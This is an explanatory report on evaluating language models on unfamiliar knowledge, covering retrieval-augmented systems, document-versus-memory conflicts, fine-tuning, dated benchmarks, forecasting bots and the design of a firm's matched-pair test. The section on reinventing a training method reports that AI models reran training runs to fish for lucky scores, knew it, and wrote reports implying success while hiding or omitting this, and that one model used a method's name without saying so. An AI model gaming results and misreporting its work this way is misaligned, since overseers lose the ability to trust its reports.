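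Each step can go wrong. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that PDF conversion errors noticeably worsened text search in a long document full of tables. Splitting the text can separate the number 2.8 from the heading that names the pumps it covers. The search may also return the public standard or an old edition of the internal one, since both are worded almost the same as the current internal edition.

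The accuracy of the whole system depends on how often it finds the right passage and what the model does in each case:

P(correct) = P(found) · P(correct | found) + P(not found) · P(correct | not found)

If the system finds the passage for 90% of questions, and the model is right 80% of the time with it and 20% without it, accuracy is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The system answers 26 of 100 questions incorrectly. In 18 of those cases, the prompt already contains the right passage, so a better search engine can't fix them. The table compares this system with another that has the same overall accuracy.

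| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage found | 90% | 70% |
| Correct when found | 80% | 97% |
| Correct when not found | 20% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| Overall accuracy with perfect search | 80% | 97% |
| Overall accuracy with perfect use of found passages | 92% | 76% |

System B needs a better search engine, and System A needs a model that makes better use of the retrieved passages. Evaluators can't tell which repair a system needs from its final answers alone. They also need to mark the passage that answers each test question and log whether the search returned it. To measure how well the model uses passages, they can run a second test that supplies the right passage for every question. Testing only the questions on which the search succeeded could overestimate this ability, because those questions may be easier.

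If a question needs several passages, retrieval succeeds only when the system finds all of them. A system that finds each passage 90% of the time, independently of the others, will find all three passages for a three-passage question only about 73% of the time.

Improving one part of a retrieval-augmented system can worsen another. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieving more passages made it more likely that the right one was among them, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell.

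### When the search fails

A model can sometimes answer correctly without the right passage, as *Sufficient Context* (2024) found on several public question sets. For the engineer's question, however, P(correct | not found) is close to zero, because the value the model learned in training is wrong for her company. The best response in that case is to report that it didn't find the limit.

Many models are bad at judging whether retrieved passages contain the answer to a question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 fairly small models that were told to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. They still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of such questions, and they refused up to 29.7% of the questions that the passages did answer. An evaluator should therefore include questions whose answers are missing from the documents, and count wrong answers and refusals separately.

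*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) shows where errors arise in a larger collection. Its benchmark, MADQA, consists of human-written questions about 800 public PDF files. The study classified 3,273 errors made by models that could search the files repeatedly. In 35.7% of them, the model had the wrong document; in 23.0%, the right document but the wrong page; and in 28.8%, the right page but the wrong answer. The other 12.6% were refusals.

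Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to find the right document for 21.4% of all questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to find it for only 4.0%, but misread the right page for 8.6%. People using the same search tool scored 82.2%, level with the best model, and 99.4% when they were given the right pages. The study concludes that search is the main bottleneck for models too, but it reports no test in which models were given the right pages.

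### When the document contradicts the model

Even if the search finds the clause, the limit it gives differs from the one the model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested which value models choose in such cases by altering facts in documents. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but 30 mg when shown the reference page, which gave that figure. It also answered 45 mg when the page was altered to give 45, but it answered 20 mg when the altered page gave 3, 12 or 300.

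| Model | Kept its own wrong value when the document was right | Kept its own right value when the document was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 7.4% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 32.7% |

Wu and colleagues count the behaviour in the last column as good because the altered documents were false, but for the engineer it would be a failure. As input to the model, her company's standard resembles the public one with a changed number, so the last column is closer to her case. That column probably overstates her risk, because many alterations were as extreme as a tenfold change and the models accepted small changes more often. The models also date from 2024.

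Newer models still have the problem. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models that were told to answer only from a supplied passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what it had learned in training than when the passage agreed with it. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. Plausible contradictions, which are more like the pump limit, also lowered every model's score. Contradictions had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, and having models restate the passage made them rely on it more. It may help to have the model quote the clause before it answers.

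Reasoning step by step can make a model less faithful to the documents it is given. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), when an official-looking document made a claim that conflicted with Claude Sonnet's own view, the model failed to report the claim as written about a third of the time. When it reasoned step by step first, only 10.3% of its responses were faithful, and it often treated the document as a parody or thought experiment. A model might react the same way to a company's internal limit if the limit looks unsafe.

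How hard it is to override a fact the model has learned with information in the prompt also depends on the model's training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) links this difficulty to how often the fact appeared in the training data and how consistently sources stated it. By that account, a famous public standard is harder to override than an obscure one.

Models can make errors on unfamiliar material without recalling memorized facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, by up to 15.7 points on one question type, but their wrong answers were rarely the original real-world ones. The invented names left little to trigger recall, whereas an internal standard uses the same words for pumps and vibration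 as the public one. An evaluator can separate recall errors from other errors by counting how many wrong answers match the public value.

A model can cite a document without using it. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on scientific questions and found that it was good at identifying the relevant documents but answered mostly from stored knowledge. It scored only 0.417 out of 1 for agreement with the sources it cited, compared with 0.758 for a system designed to check citations. It still led the official ranking, since stored knowledge of published science is often correct. A model that answers from stored knowledge could likewise give the engineer 4.5 while citing the right internal standard.

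### Putting the whole document in the prompt

If the company knows which standard applies, it can skip the search and put the whole standard in the prompt. This avoids separating a table from its heading, but the standard can still conflict with what the model learned in training. CL-bench also suggests that models can overlook requirements in long documents.

Giving the model a whole document also costs more than giving it retrieved passages. *ChipMind* (2025) describes an industrial chip specification of 51,000 tokens. At the GPT-4o price in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026), including the full specification in the prompt would cost about 14 cents per question. Including ten retrieved passages from the longer documents in that study would cost about 1.2 cents per question.

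Whether giving a model the whole document instead of retrieved passages is worth the extra computation depends on the model. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes an early comparison in which a Llama 2 model did as well with retrieved passages as a version that read the full document. GPT-4 later did better with whole documents on several benchmarks. The evidence for chip specifications is limited. *ChipMind*'s test has only 25 questions, so a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

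### Training on the company's documents

The company could instead change the model's weights. Continued pre-training trains the model on the text of the documents, while fine-tuning usually trains it on questions with answers, such as the pump question and "2.8". The engineer then needs no document, but she has no clause to check the answer against. If the company lowers the limit to 2.5, it has to train the model again.

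Sturm and colleagues, most of them at BMW, compared fine-tuning and retrieval on the same questions about car manuals and internal fault reports, and retrieval consistently did better. The models were old (GPT-4o and Llama 3), and GPT-4o both wrote the questions and graded the answers. BMW can't release the documents, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

Retrieval also did better than fine-tuning in a comparison on telecom standards. In *Telco-oRAG* (2025), three retrieval systems correctly answered 78.4% to 80.9% of questions about Release 18 of the mobile network standards, while a model fine-tuned on telecom documents correctly answered 57.1%. One of the retrieval systems, at 79.1%, used the same size of Llama 3 model as the fine-tuned one, so size doesn't explain the difference. But the fine-tuned model's training documents came from various releases and may have included little of Release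 18. These standards are also public, unlike the engineer's.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 7-billion-parameter models on four-option questions about events after their training cutoff. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% unaided, 32.0% after continued pre-training, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after fine-tuning. These results seem to favour fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning questions came from the same event descriptions as the test questions, so some were probably rewordings of test questions.

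The researchers updated only part of the models' attention layers, which combine information from different words, and this may also have affected the results. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that a model learned 1% of a set of new facts when they trained only these layers, and 94.6% when they trained the whole model. The poor result for continued pre-training may therefore be due to the training settings rather than the method. The high score for fine-tuning may come partly from patterns in the wording of the questions.

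Continued pre-training works better when the facts appear in many forms. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on a large set of synthetic texts derived from a small document collection. Without access to the documents, the model's accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, more than 80% of the gain from retrieval. Adding retrieval to the trained model helped further. These results fit Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models learn facts poorly when few documents mention them.

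### How new facts damage old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it forget others. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 8,000 facts the models could already recall and 8,000 they couldn't, then tested them on other facts they could recall beforehand. Accuracy on this test peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the new facts. A model fine-tuned only on facts it could already recall ended at 95.8%, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

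New facts caused the most forgetting when they resembled facts the model already knew. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. An internal standard that shares its vocabulary with public ones may be closer to the Bergadena case, so training on it could make the model less accurate about the public limits.

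Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that models lose old facts quickly and learn new ones slowly, and that mixing old facts into the training data only partly helps. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists three other controlled studies in which unfamiliar facts raised hallucination. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion weights, so the size of the effect in leading models is uncertain.

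### The cost of a correct answer

Sturm and colleagues estimate what a correct answer costs once people's time is included:

C = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

G is the cost of running the model once, V is the cost of checking its answer, and H is the cost of finding the answer by hand. S is the model's success rate, and R is the chance that a user tries again after a failure. The researchers set V at $0.10 and H at $1.

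By this formula, the model saves money only if S is greater than (G + V)/H, whatever R is. At these prices, the threshold is about 10%. An unadapted model cost $1.43 per correct answer on the fault reports, more than doing the work by hand, so it must have been right less than about 10% of the time.

Retrieval raises the cost of running GPT-4o on these questions from about 0.15 cents to 1.2 cents, still far below the 10 cents for checking. Fine-tuning it on the fault reports costs about $14 at the study's prices, but hosting the fine-tuned model costs $1.70 an hour, or $286 a week. The formula also assumes that checking catches every error, so it leaves out the cost of mistakes an engineer might accept, such as a plausible 4.5.

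### Four ways to supply a private library

Zhang and colleagues directly compared several methods on programming tasks that used a recent library. They tested three small models with no documentation, with retrieved documentation and with the documentation for every function a task required. They also had each model write practice problems from the documentation, discard those that failed automatic checks and train on the rest. The table shows the share of tasks solved at the first attempt.

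| Model | None | Retrieved | All required | Trained | Trained, with all required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.4% | 15.0% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.4% | 28.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 15.7% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.8% |

The search returned only 22.9% of the functions the tasks required, which explains why retrieval helped so little. On a second library, the best of three search methods found 10.4%. Perfect search would have helped a lot, but two of the three models would still have failed most of the tasks, so both the search and the models needed to improve.

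Training did better here than in the fact-learning studies, perhaps because the models trained on thousands of examples of using the functions instead of memorising isolated values. Training lowered first-attempt scores on HumanEval, which doesn't need the library, by at most 6 points. Adding retrieved library documentation to the same problems lowered scores by 10 to 22 points, so a system should search private documents only when a question requires them. Mohammadi and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models may need such training less.

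### An agent that opens files and runs checks

To answer the engineer's question, an agent could search for the pump type, open the internal standard, follow a reference to a table in an annex and check the register for a newer edition. It could then run a script to compare the pump's measured vibration with the limit. If the first search fails, the agent can try different search terms.

Repeated searching can help a lot. On MADQA, GPT-5 scored 49.6% with OpenAI's ready-made file search and 77.7% as an agent with a keyword search tool. Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 78.6% to 82.2%. It needed repeated searches to reach the higher score, and after one search it had only about 12% of the answers right, compared with about 50% for people.

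Simple search tools can work well. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) found that agents using grep, a plain text search, did better than agents using embeddings, although the test covered only 116 questions about past chats. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) found that giving grep agents a document's section structure raised their average accuracy from 55% to 65% but increased the cost by about half. An agent that could open whole sections was more accurate and cheaper than the grep agents, with or without the structure.

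An agent without limits can become expensive. In one MADQA setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code to work through the files. It read more than 270 million tokens at a cost of $850, or about $1.70 per question, and scored 70.5%, compared with 80.6% when it used the ordinary search tool.

Running checks is most useful when errors are visible. In *Learning from Execution* (2026), models run their code for a private library and turn the successes and failures into usage guidelines for later tasks. But if an agent takes the pump's vibration limit from a superseded standard, its script will run without an error message and approve the pump against the wrong limit. The company therefore has to give the agent a reliable record of which edition is in force.

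## Questions answered only after training ended

Benchmark designers keep out memorised answers by using dated tests, which include only questions whose answers appeared after a model's training cutoff. If a company lowers its pump limit in November, for example, a model trained before then cannot have learned the new limit.

A model can sometimes answer a new question using only what it learned in training. Suppose its training ended in January 2026, and in November someone asks it for the best move in a chess position from the previous day's game and for the parking fee that a town council has just set. The model may find the chess move using rules and tactics it learned thoroughly, but it can't work out the fee by reasoning.

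Both questions would pass a date filter, so an entirely new benchmark can still contain few questions like the one about the fee. Its scores can then hide a gap, just as an old benchmark's can.

### New bugs in old projects

SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark run by the cloud company Nebius, continually collects problems that programmers have recently fixed in open-source projects, so testers can score a model on fixes made after its release. The projects themselves may be years old, though, and they use a common programming language. The model also receives the current code. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can repair bugs without remembering the fix, but weaker evidence about how it would do on a codebase it has never seen. *NovelAPIBench* comes closer to testing new knowledge, because its tasks depend on functions that libraries recently added or changed.

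Fresh batches of tasks are often small. On 50 tasks, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The tasks may also become harder or easier over time, which makes a drop in scores after the training cutoff difficult to interpret.

Comparing two models with different cutoffs helps. Suppose model A's training ended in January and model B's in July. On tasks from before January, A solves 60% and B solves 64%. On tasks from February to June, A solves 50% and B solves 60%. Both scores fell, so the later tasks are probably harder. But A lost 10 points and B lost 4, which is what one would expect if B had trained on some of the later fixes. (B might also just cope better with hard tasks.)

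### Reinventing a training method

A model can have all the knowledge that a discovery's human authors had and still fail to make the discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published one. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and had no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide when to stop.

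Epoch AI compared each model's method with a strong older method and with SDPO:

share of the gain = (model's method − older method) / (SDPO − older method)

If the older method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, a new method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15% of the gain.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35%, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results after similar running times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

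Both models' write-ups implied that the models had succeeded. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten equally good runs will score about 1.5 points above their average. Both models' transcripts show that they recognised the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that uses a model for research would have to check the experiments as well as read the report.

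By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its own write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The researchers also tested Fable 5 with the text of the paper in its prompt. No model matched the original result, whether it remembered the paper or was given the text.

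Sol and Fable 5 had to invent a method and make it work, whereas Astra only had to apply one from its training data. Astra's higher score therefore isn't evidence that it is better at inventing methods. Other models with the method in their training data also fell short, so the lack of a method can't be the only reason Sol scored just 15%.

The 15% also doesn't measure how a model performs when it lacks a document it needs. SDPO builds on published research, much of which Sol could have learned, but nobody can deduce a company's pump limit from such research. SDPO is also a demanding comparison because it is a success that its inventors chose to publish, and another human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might have found nothing.

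Other experiments have had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access work on optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's weights. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the most successful components resembled published ones.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished papers. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each paper's main question. The original authors then reviewed and rejected both agents' papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. But the agents' logs also show that they dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

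### A new answer from published mathematics

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an influential assumption about the limits of computing. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Checking all the choices can take 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, so a better algorithm could reduce the exponent only by a constant factor.

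Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out a much smaller factor, it is

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

where O(...) hides a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any fixed c. It approaches zero very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 when n is 2¹⁶ (65,536) and is still 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, far more variables than any computer could store. The result therefore overturns a theory without making ordinary 3-SAT problems faster to solve.

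Both companies formalised their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This made it possible to test a model on a question whose answer nobody knew. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words.

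The model couldn't have memorised the refutation, but much of the mathematics it needed was available in print. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including an algorithms textbook, many studies of 3-SAT and related problems, and several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Anthropic's researchers helped Claude improve the presentation, so the list isn't a record of what the model used when it found the algorithm. Anthropic didn't state in its account of the discovery whether the model could search the web, which could have given it useful background but not the answer.

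Much of the literature also assumed the opposite answer, with hundreds of studies relying on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), although Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted it in public. The experiments with altered documents showed that models can have difficulty overriding what they learned in training. A model can test an accepted belief in mathematics by checking a proof step by step, but it has no comparable way to discover that a company's pump limit is stricter than the public one.

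The refutation is strong evidence that models can reach important new answers from familiar knowledge, but a single success doesn't show how often they do so. Companies announce the open problems their models solve and have less reason to list the failures, so a set of problems chosen in advance gives a better idea of the rate. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports on ten research-level problems from a project called First Proof. The best system got six or seven basically right in June 2026, and none of the four competitors solved three of the problems. Johannes Schmitt, who worked on one of the systems, told Nature that some attempts lacked one unexpected idea that the human solution used.

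The Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer works as a test question for future models. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another from November. A model trained on these proofs could reproduce one, just as GPT-6 Astra drew on its memory of SDPO.

### Forecasting with live news

Questions about the future most clearly test a model outside its training data, because the answers don't exist when it responds. Metaculus' *FutureEval* is a series of forecasting tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to estimate the chances of future events. The main tournament takes place every four months. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid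 their forecasts from the bots.

Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals. It picks the bots by their results on questions the professionals don't answer, so luck on the shared questions can't affect the selection. The figures in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

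| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

By summer 2026 the difference between the professional and bot teams was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. In spring, for example, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been ahead by several points. In summer, four individual professionals still beat every bot, and six finished in the top ten.

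Other forecasting tests give similar results. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a regularly updated set of questions.

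The bots combine recent news with what they learned in training, which can include how often companies miss their targets or how long a stock market listing usually takes. Metaculus's own bots receive the question, background, the exact rules for deciding the answer, a summary of the news and the date. The winner of the spring tournament ran several search services at once.

An older model can compete with newer ones on current questions if it is given the news. In spring 2026, Metaculus had many models forecast events from that year, giving them all the same instructions and news service. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, averaged 8.46 points against the other models, about the same as the much newer GPT-5.2, which averaged 8.62 at its high reasoning setting. Each average has a margin of error of over 3 points, and the models differ in more than their training cutoffs.

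Live search can also let a bot copy other people's forecasts. Even if the professionals' forecasts are hidden, it may find a betting market on the same event. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI whose forecasts are tied to market prices will change them whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting to the news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument. It also cites Metaculus's professionals as winning every season by a large margin, which was not true of spring or summer 2026. Its point that Metaculus questions are short-term is fair, since the spring questions all had answers by May.

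Models that do well on ordinary forecasts may do worse on less familiar kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts of how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year before the article, and that models did significantly worse on them and did not seem to fully understand them. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

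### When new questions aren't new enough

To filter questions by date, testers need to know when the model's training ended and when the answer first appeared. If the training cutoff is undocumented, they can use the model's release date instead, but that excludes every question answered between the two dates. An answer may also be public before its recorded date. Programmers may discuss a bug fix in public weeks before they adopt it, and researchers may present a theorem in a lecture before they post the paper.

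A model with internet access can look up the answer to a dated question once it is published, so the question stops being a useful test sooner. If someone ran Metaculus's spring questions again today with search switched on, a bot could look up how many cars Tesla delivered. Limiting the search to pages from before the event helps only if the dates are reliable and nobody has since updated the pages. Epoch AI avoided the problem by cutting off the internet, and the test with unpublished papers avoided it by using answers that weren't online. Cutting off the internet also changes the task for questions about recent events, because the model can't read the news that a forecaster normally would.

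A new question can also closely resemble older ones. A new programming problem may restate one from ten years ago in different words, and a new ARC-AGI grid puzzle has the same form as the published ones. Tesla's deliveries in one quarter are often close to those in the same quarter a year earlier, so a model can make a reasonable estimate from old figures.

The same problem affects questions about rules. Suppose a test asks for this year's parking fee in 100 towns, and 90 of them kept last year's fee. A model that answers with last year's fees will score 90%, although it will get every changed fee wrong.

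## How to design a test that measures the gap

A test of 100 parking fees can pass every date check even if a model could answer 90 of the questions using last year's fees. The other designs in earlier sections also block one shortcut each, such as reciting a published answer, but leave others open.

| Design | What it isolates | What it can confuse with unfamiliarity | How it wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
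| Private set (SWE-bench Pro) | Success without training on the test items | Harder or more flawed tasks in the hidden part | Items leak, or developers train on similar tasks |
| Dated items (SWE-rebench, FutureEval) | Success without training on the answers | Later tasks that happen to be harder | Newer models train on the answers |
| Altered items (MaxxBench, the changed tax rules) | Reliance on a remembered version | Extra difficulty, odd wording or a faulty new answer key | Developers train on the altered versions too |
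| Matched pairs (pandas and Monkey) | The effect of familiar content | Any other difference between the two versions | The unfamiliar version enters training data |
| Grouping by rarity (document counts for BLOOM) | How accuracy changes with the number of training documents | Rare subjects that are hard for other reasons | Each new model needs a new count |
| Runs with and without the document (CL-bench) | What supplied knowledge adds | Missing data, such as measurements, on a familiar subject | The model learns the document, so its score without it rises |

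A private or dated question can still concern a subject the training data covers thoroughly. Only matched pairs and grouping by rarity compare familiar with unfamiliar content, and grouping by rarity requires training data that outsiders can search. A firm that wants to measure the gap on its own material can use matched pairs and run each question with and without the relevant document.

### A four-cell test for one firm

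Suppose the pump engineer's company wants to know how far it can rely on a model to answer questions about its internal standard. It writes 400 pairs of questions, each with one question about the public standard and one about the internal standard. The questions in a pair are matched by the type of answer (a limit, an inspection interval, a material) and the number of clauses the answer depends on. Every question names its standard, because otherwise the public standard's answer would be reasonable for both. The model answers each question once with the relevant pages in its prompt and once without them, for a total of 1,600 answers.

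The firm picks the pages by hand, so that a failed search doesn't count as a failure to read. It also keeps the public and internal pages about the same length. For the runs without the document, it could fill the prompt with pages from an unrelated standard to control for prompt length.

The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Document withheld | Document supplied | Gain from the document |
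|---|---|---|---|
| Public standard | 85% | 92% | 7 points |
| Internal standard | 12% | 80% | 68 points |
| Gap | 73 points | 12 points | 61 points |

The gap is 73 points when an engineer attaches nothing to her question and 12 points when she always attaches the right pages. This 61-point difference means that missing facts account for most of the shortfall. It also equals the 68-point gain from attaching internal documents minus the 7-point gain from attaching public ones. The 61 points don't measure how much better the model reads internal documents than public ones, because its score on the public standard had only 15 points left to gain.

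Other results would call for other remedies. If the model scored 45% on the internal standard with the document, the gap would still be 47 points, and a better search engine couldn't close it, so the firm would need a model that makes better use of the pages. If the model scored 70% on the internal standard without the document, the two standards would probably give the same result on most points. The firm should then separately analyse the questions on which they differ.

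### Human experts as a check on difficulty

The remaining 12 points could be due to the model using public values it learned in training, the internal standard being badly written, or its questions being harder. The firm can check by giving human engineers both sets of questions and the documents.

The choice of engineers matters because the firm's own staff know the internal standard and most outsiders in the trade know the public one. New recruits from a neighbouring field may know neither. If they score 95% on the public questions and 90% on the internal ones, difficulty could explain about 5 of the 12 points. Their mistakes will also reveal ambiguous clauses and errors in the answer key. A second group that works without the documents can show which answers people can guess from general engineering knowledge.

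Subtracting the 5 points is only a rough correction, because questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) notes that models did about as well on the hardest questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, as on the easier ones.

### Repeated runs and abstention

A model may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this variation from the luck of which questions are in the test. With n questions and K runs of each,

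variance of the average score = (V + W/K) / n

V measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and W how much its results vary between runs of the same question. Extra runs per question reduce only W's contribution to the variance of the average score. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Four runs per question then give half the variance of one run, but even unlimited runs would leave a third of it, so repeating a few questions many times can't replace writing more questions.

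In another of Miller's examples, a comparison of two models on 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour. The firm should test at the temperature its engineers will use and report how many questions the model gets right in every run.

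Accuracy alone is a poor score when a model answers internal questions without the document, because the best answer is usually that it doesn't have the standard. The firm can instead deduct a point for each wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience does, and state this rule in the prompt. The table gives hypothetical results for two models on 100 internal questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
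|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, document withheld | 12 | 80 | 8 | −68 |
| Model B, document withheld | 5 | 10 | 85 | −5 |
| Model A, document supplied | 80 | 18 | 2 | 62 |
| Model B, document supplied | 72 | 8 | 20 | 64 |

Model A gets more right answers in both conditions, but without the document it also gives 80 wrong ones. Most of Model B's abstentions in that condition are warranted. When the document is provided, the answer is on the page, so Model B fails the user on the 20 questions it leaves unanswered, even though its score is slightly higher. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the share of tasks attempted alongside the net score. With the document, that share is 98% for Model A and 80% for Model B. If a wrong limit could lead to an accident, the firm should also raise the penalty for wrong answers.

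### How many questions the test needs

Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% on familiar tasks and 50% on unfamiliar ones. With too few tasks, the test could easily miss that difference. Researchers commonly ask for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of reporting one if there is none. For two separate groups of tasks, the number needed in each group is

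n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, this is

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

tasks per group, or 770 in total. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. The invented 12-point gap between 92% and 80% needs only 128 per group, since scores near 100% vary less.

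Pairing can reduce these numbers. If the two questions in a pair are equally demanding, a model will tend to get both right or both wrong, and comparing them within the pair removes that shared variation. The formula for pairs replaces the 0.49 in the calculation with

0.24 + 0.25 − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how far success on one question goes with success on the other. If the correlation is 0.5, the covariance is about 0.12, the sum falls to about 0.245, and 193 pairs are enough, which means 386 tasks instead of 770. If the correlation is zero, the firm still needs 385 pairs, so it should estimate the correlation from a small pilot before deciding how many pairs to write.

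*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired pass-or-fail results. The test uses only the pairs in which one answer is right and the other is wrong. Suppose the model solves only the familiar question in 34 of the 193 pairs and only the unfamiliar one in 15. The test statistic is (34 − 15)² / (34 + 15) = 7.4. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

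All of these calculations treat the questions, or the pairs, as independent. If 20 questions depend on one confusing table, a model that misreads it may fail them all. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so the test was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

How to treat the clusters depends on what the firm wants to learn. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes a benchmark with a fixed mix of sources from one whose sources represent a wider population. If the firm cares only about its five current standards, it can treat them as fixed and sample questions within each. If it wants to predict results on standards it hasn't written yet, it has a sample of only five standards, no matter how many questions it writes about them.

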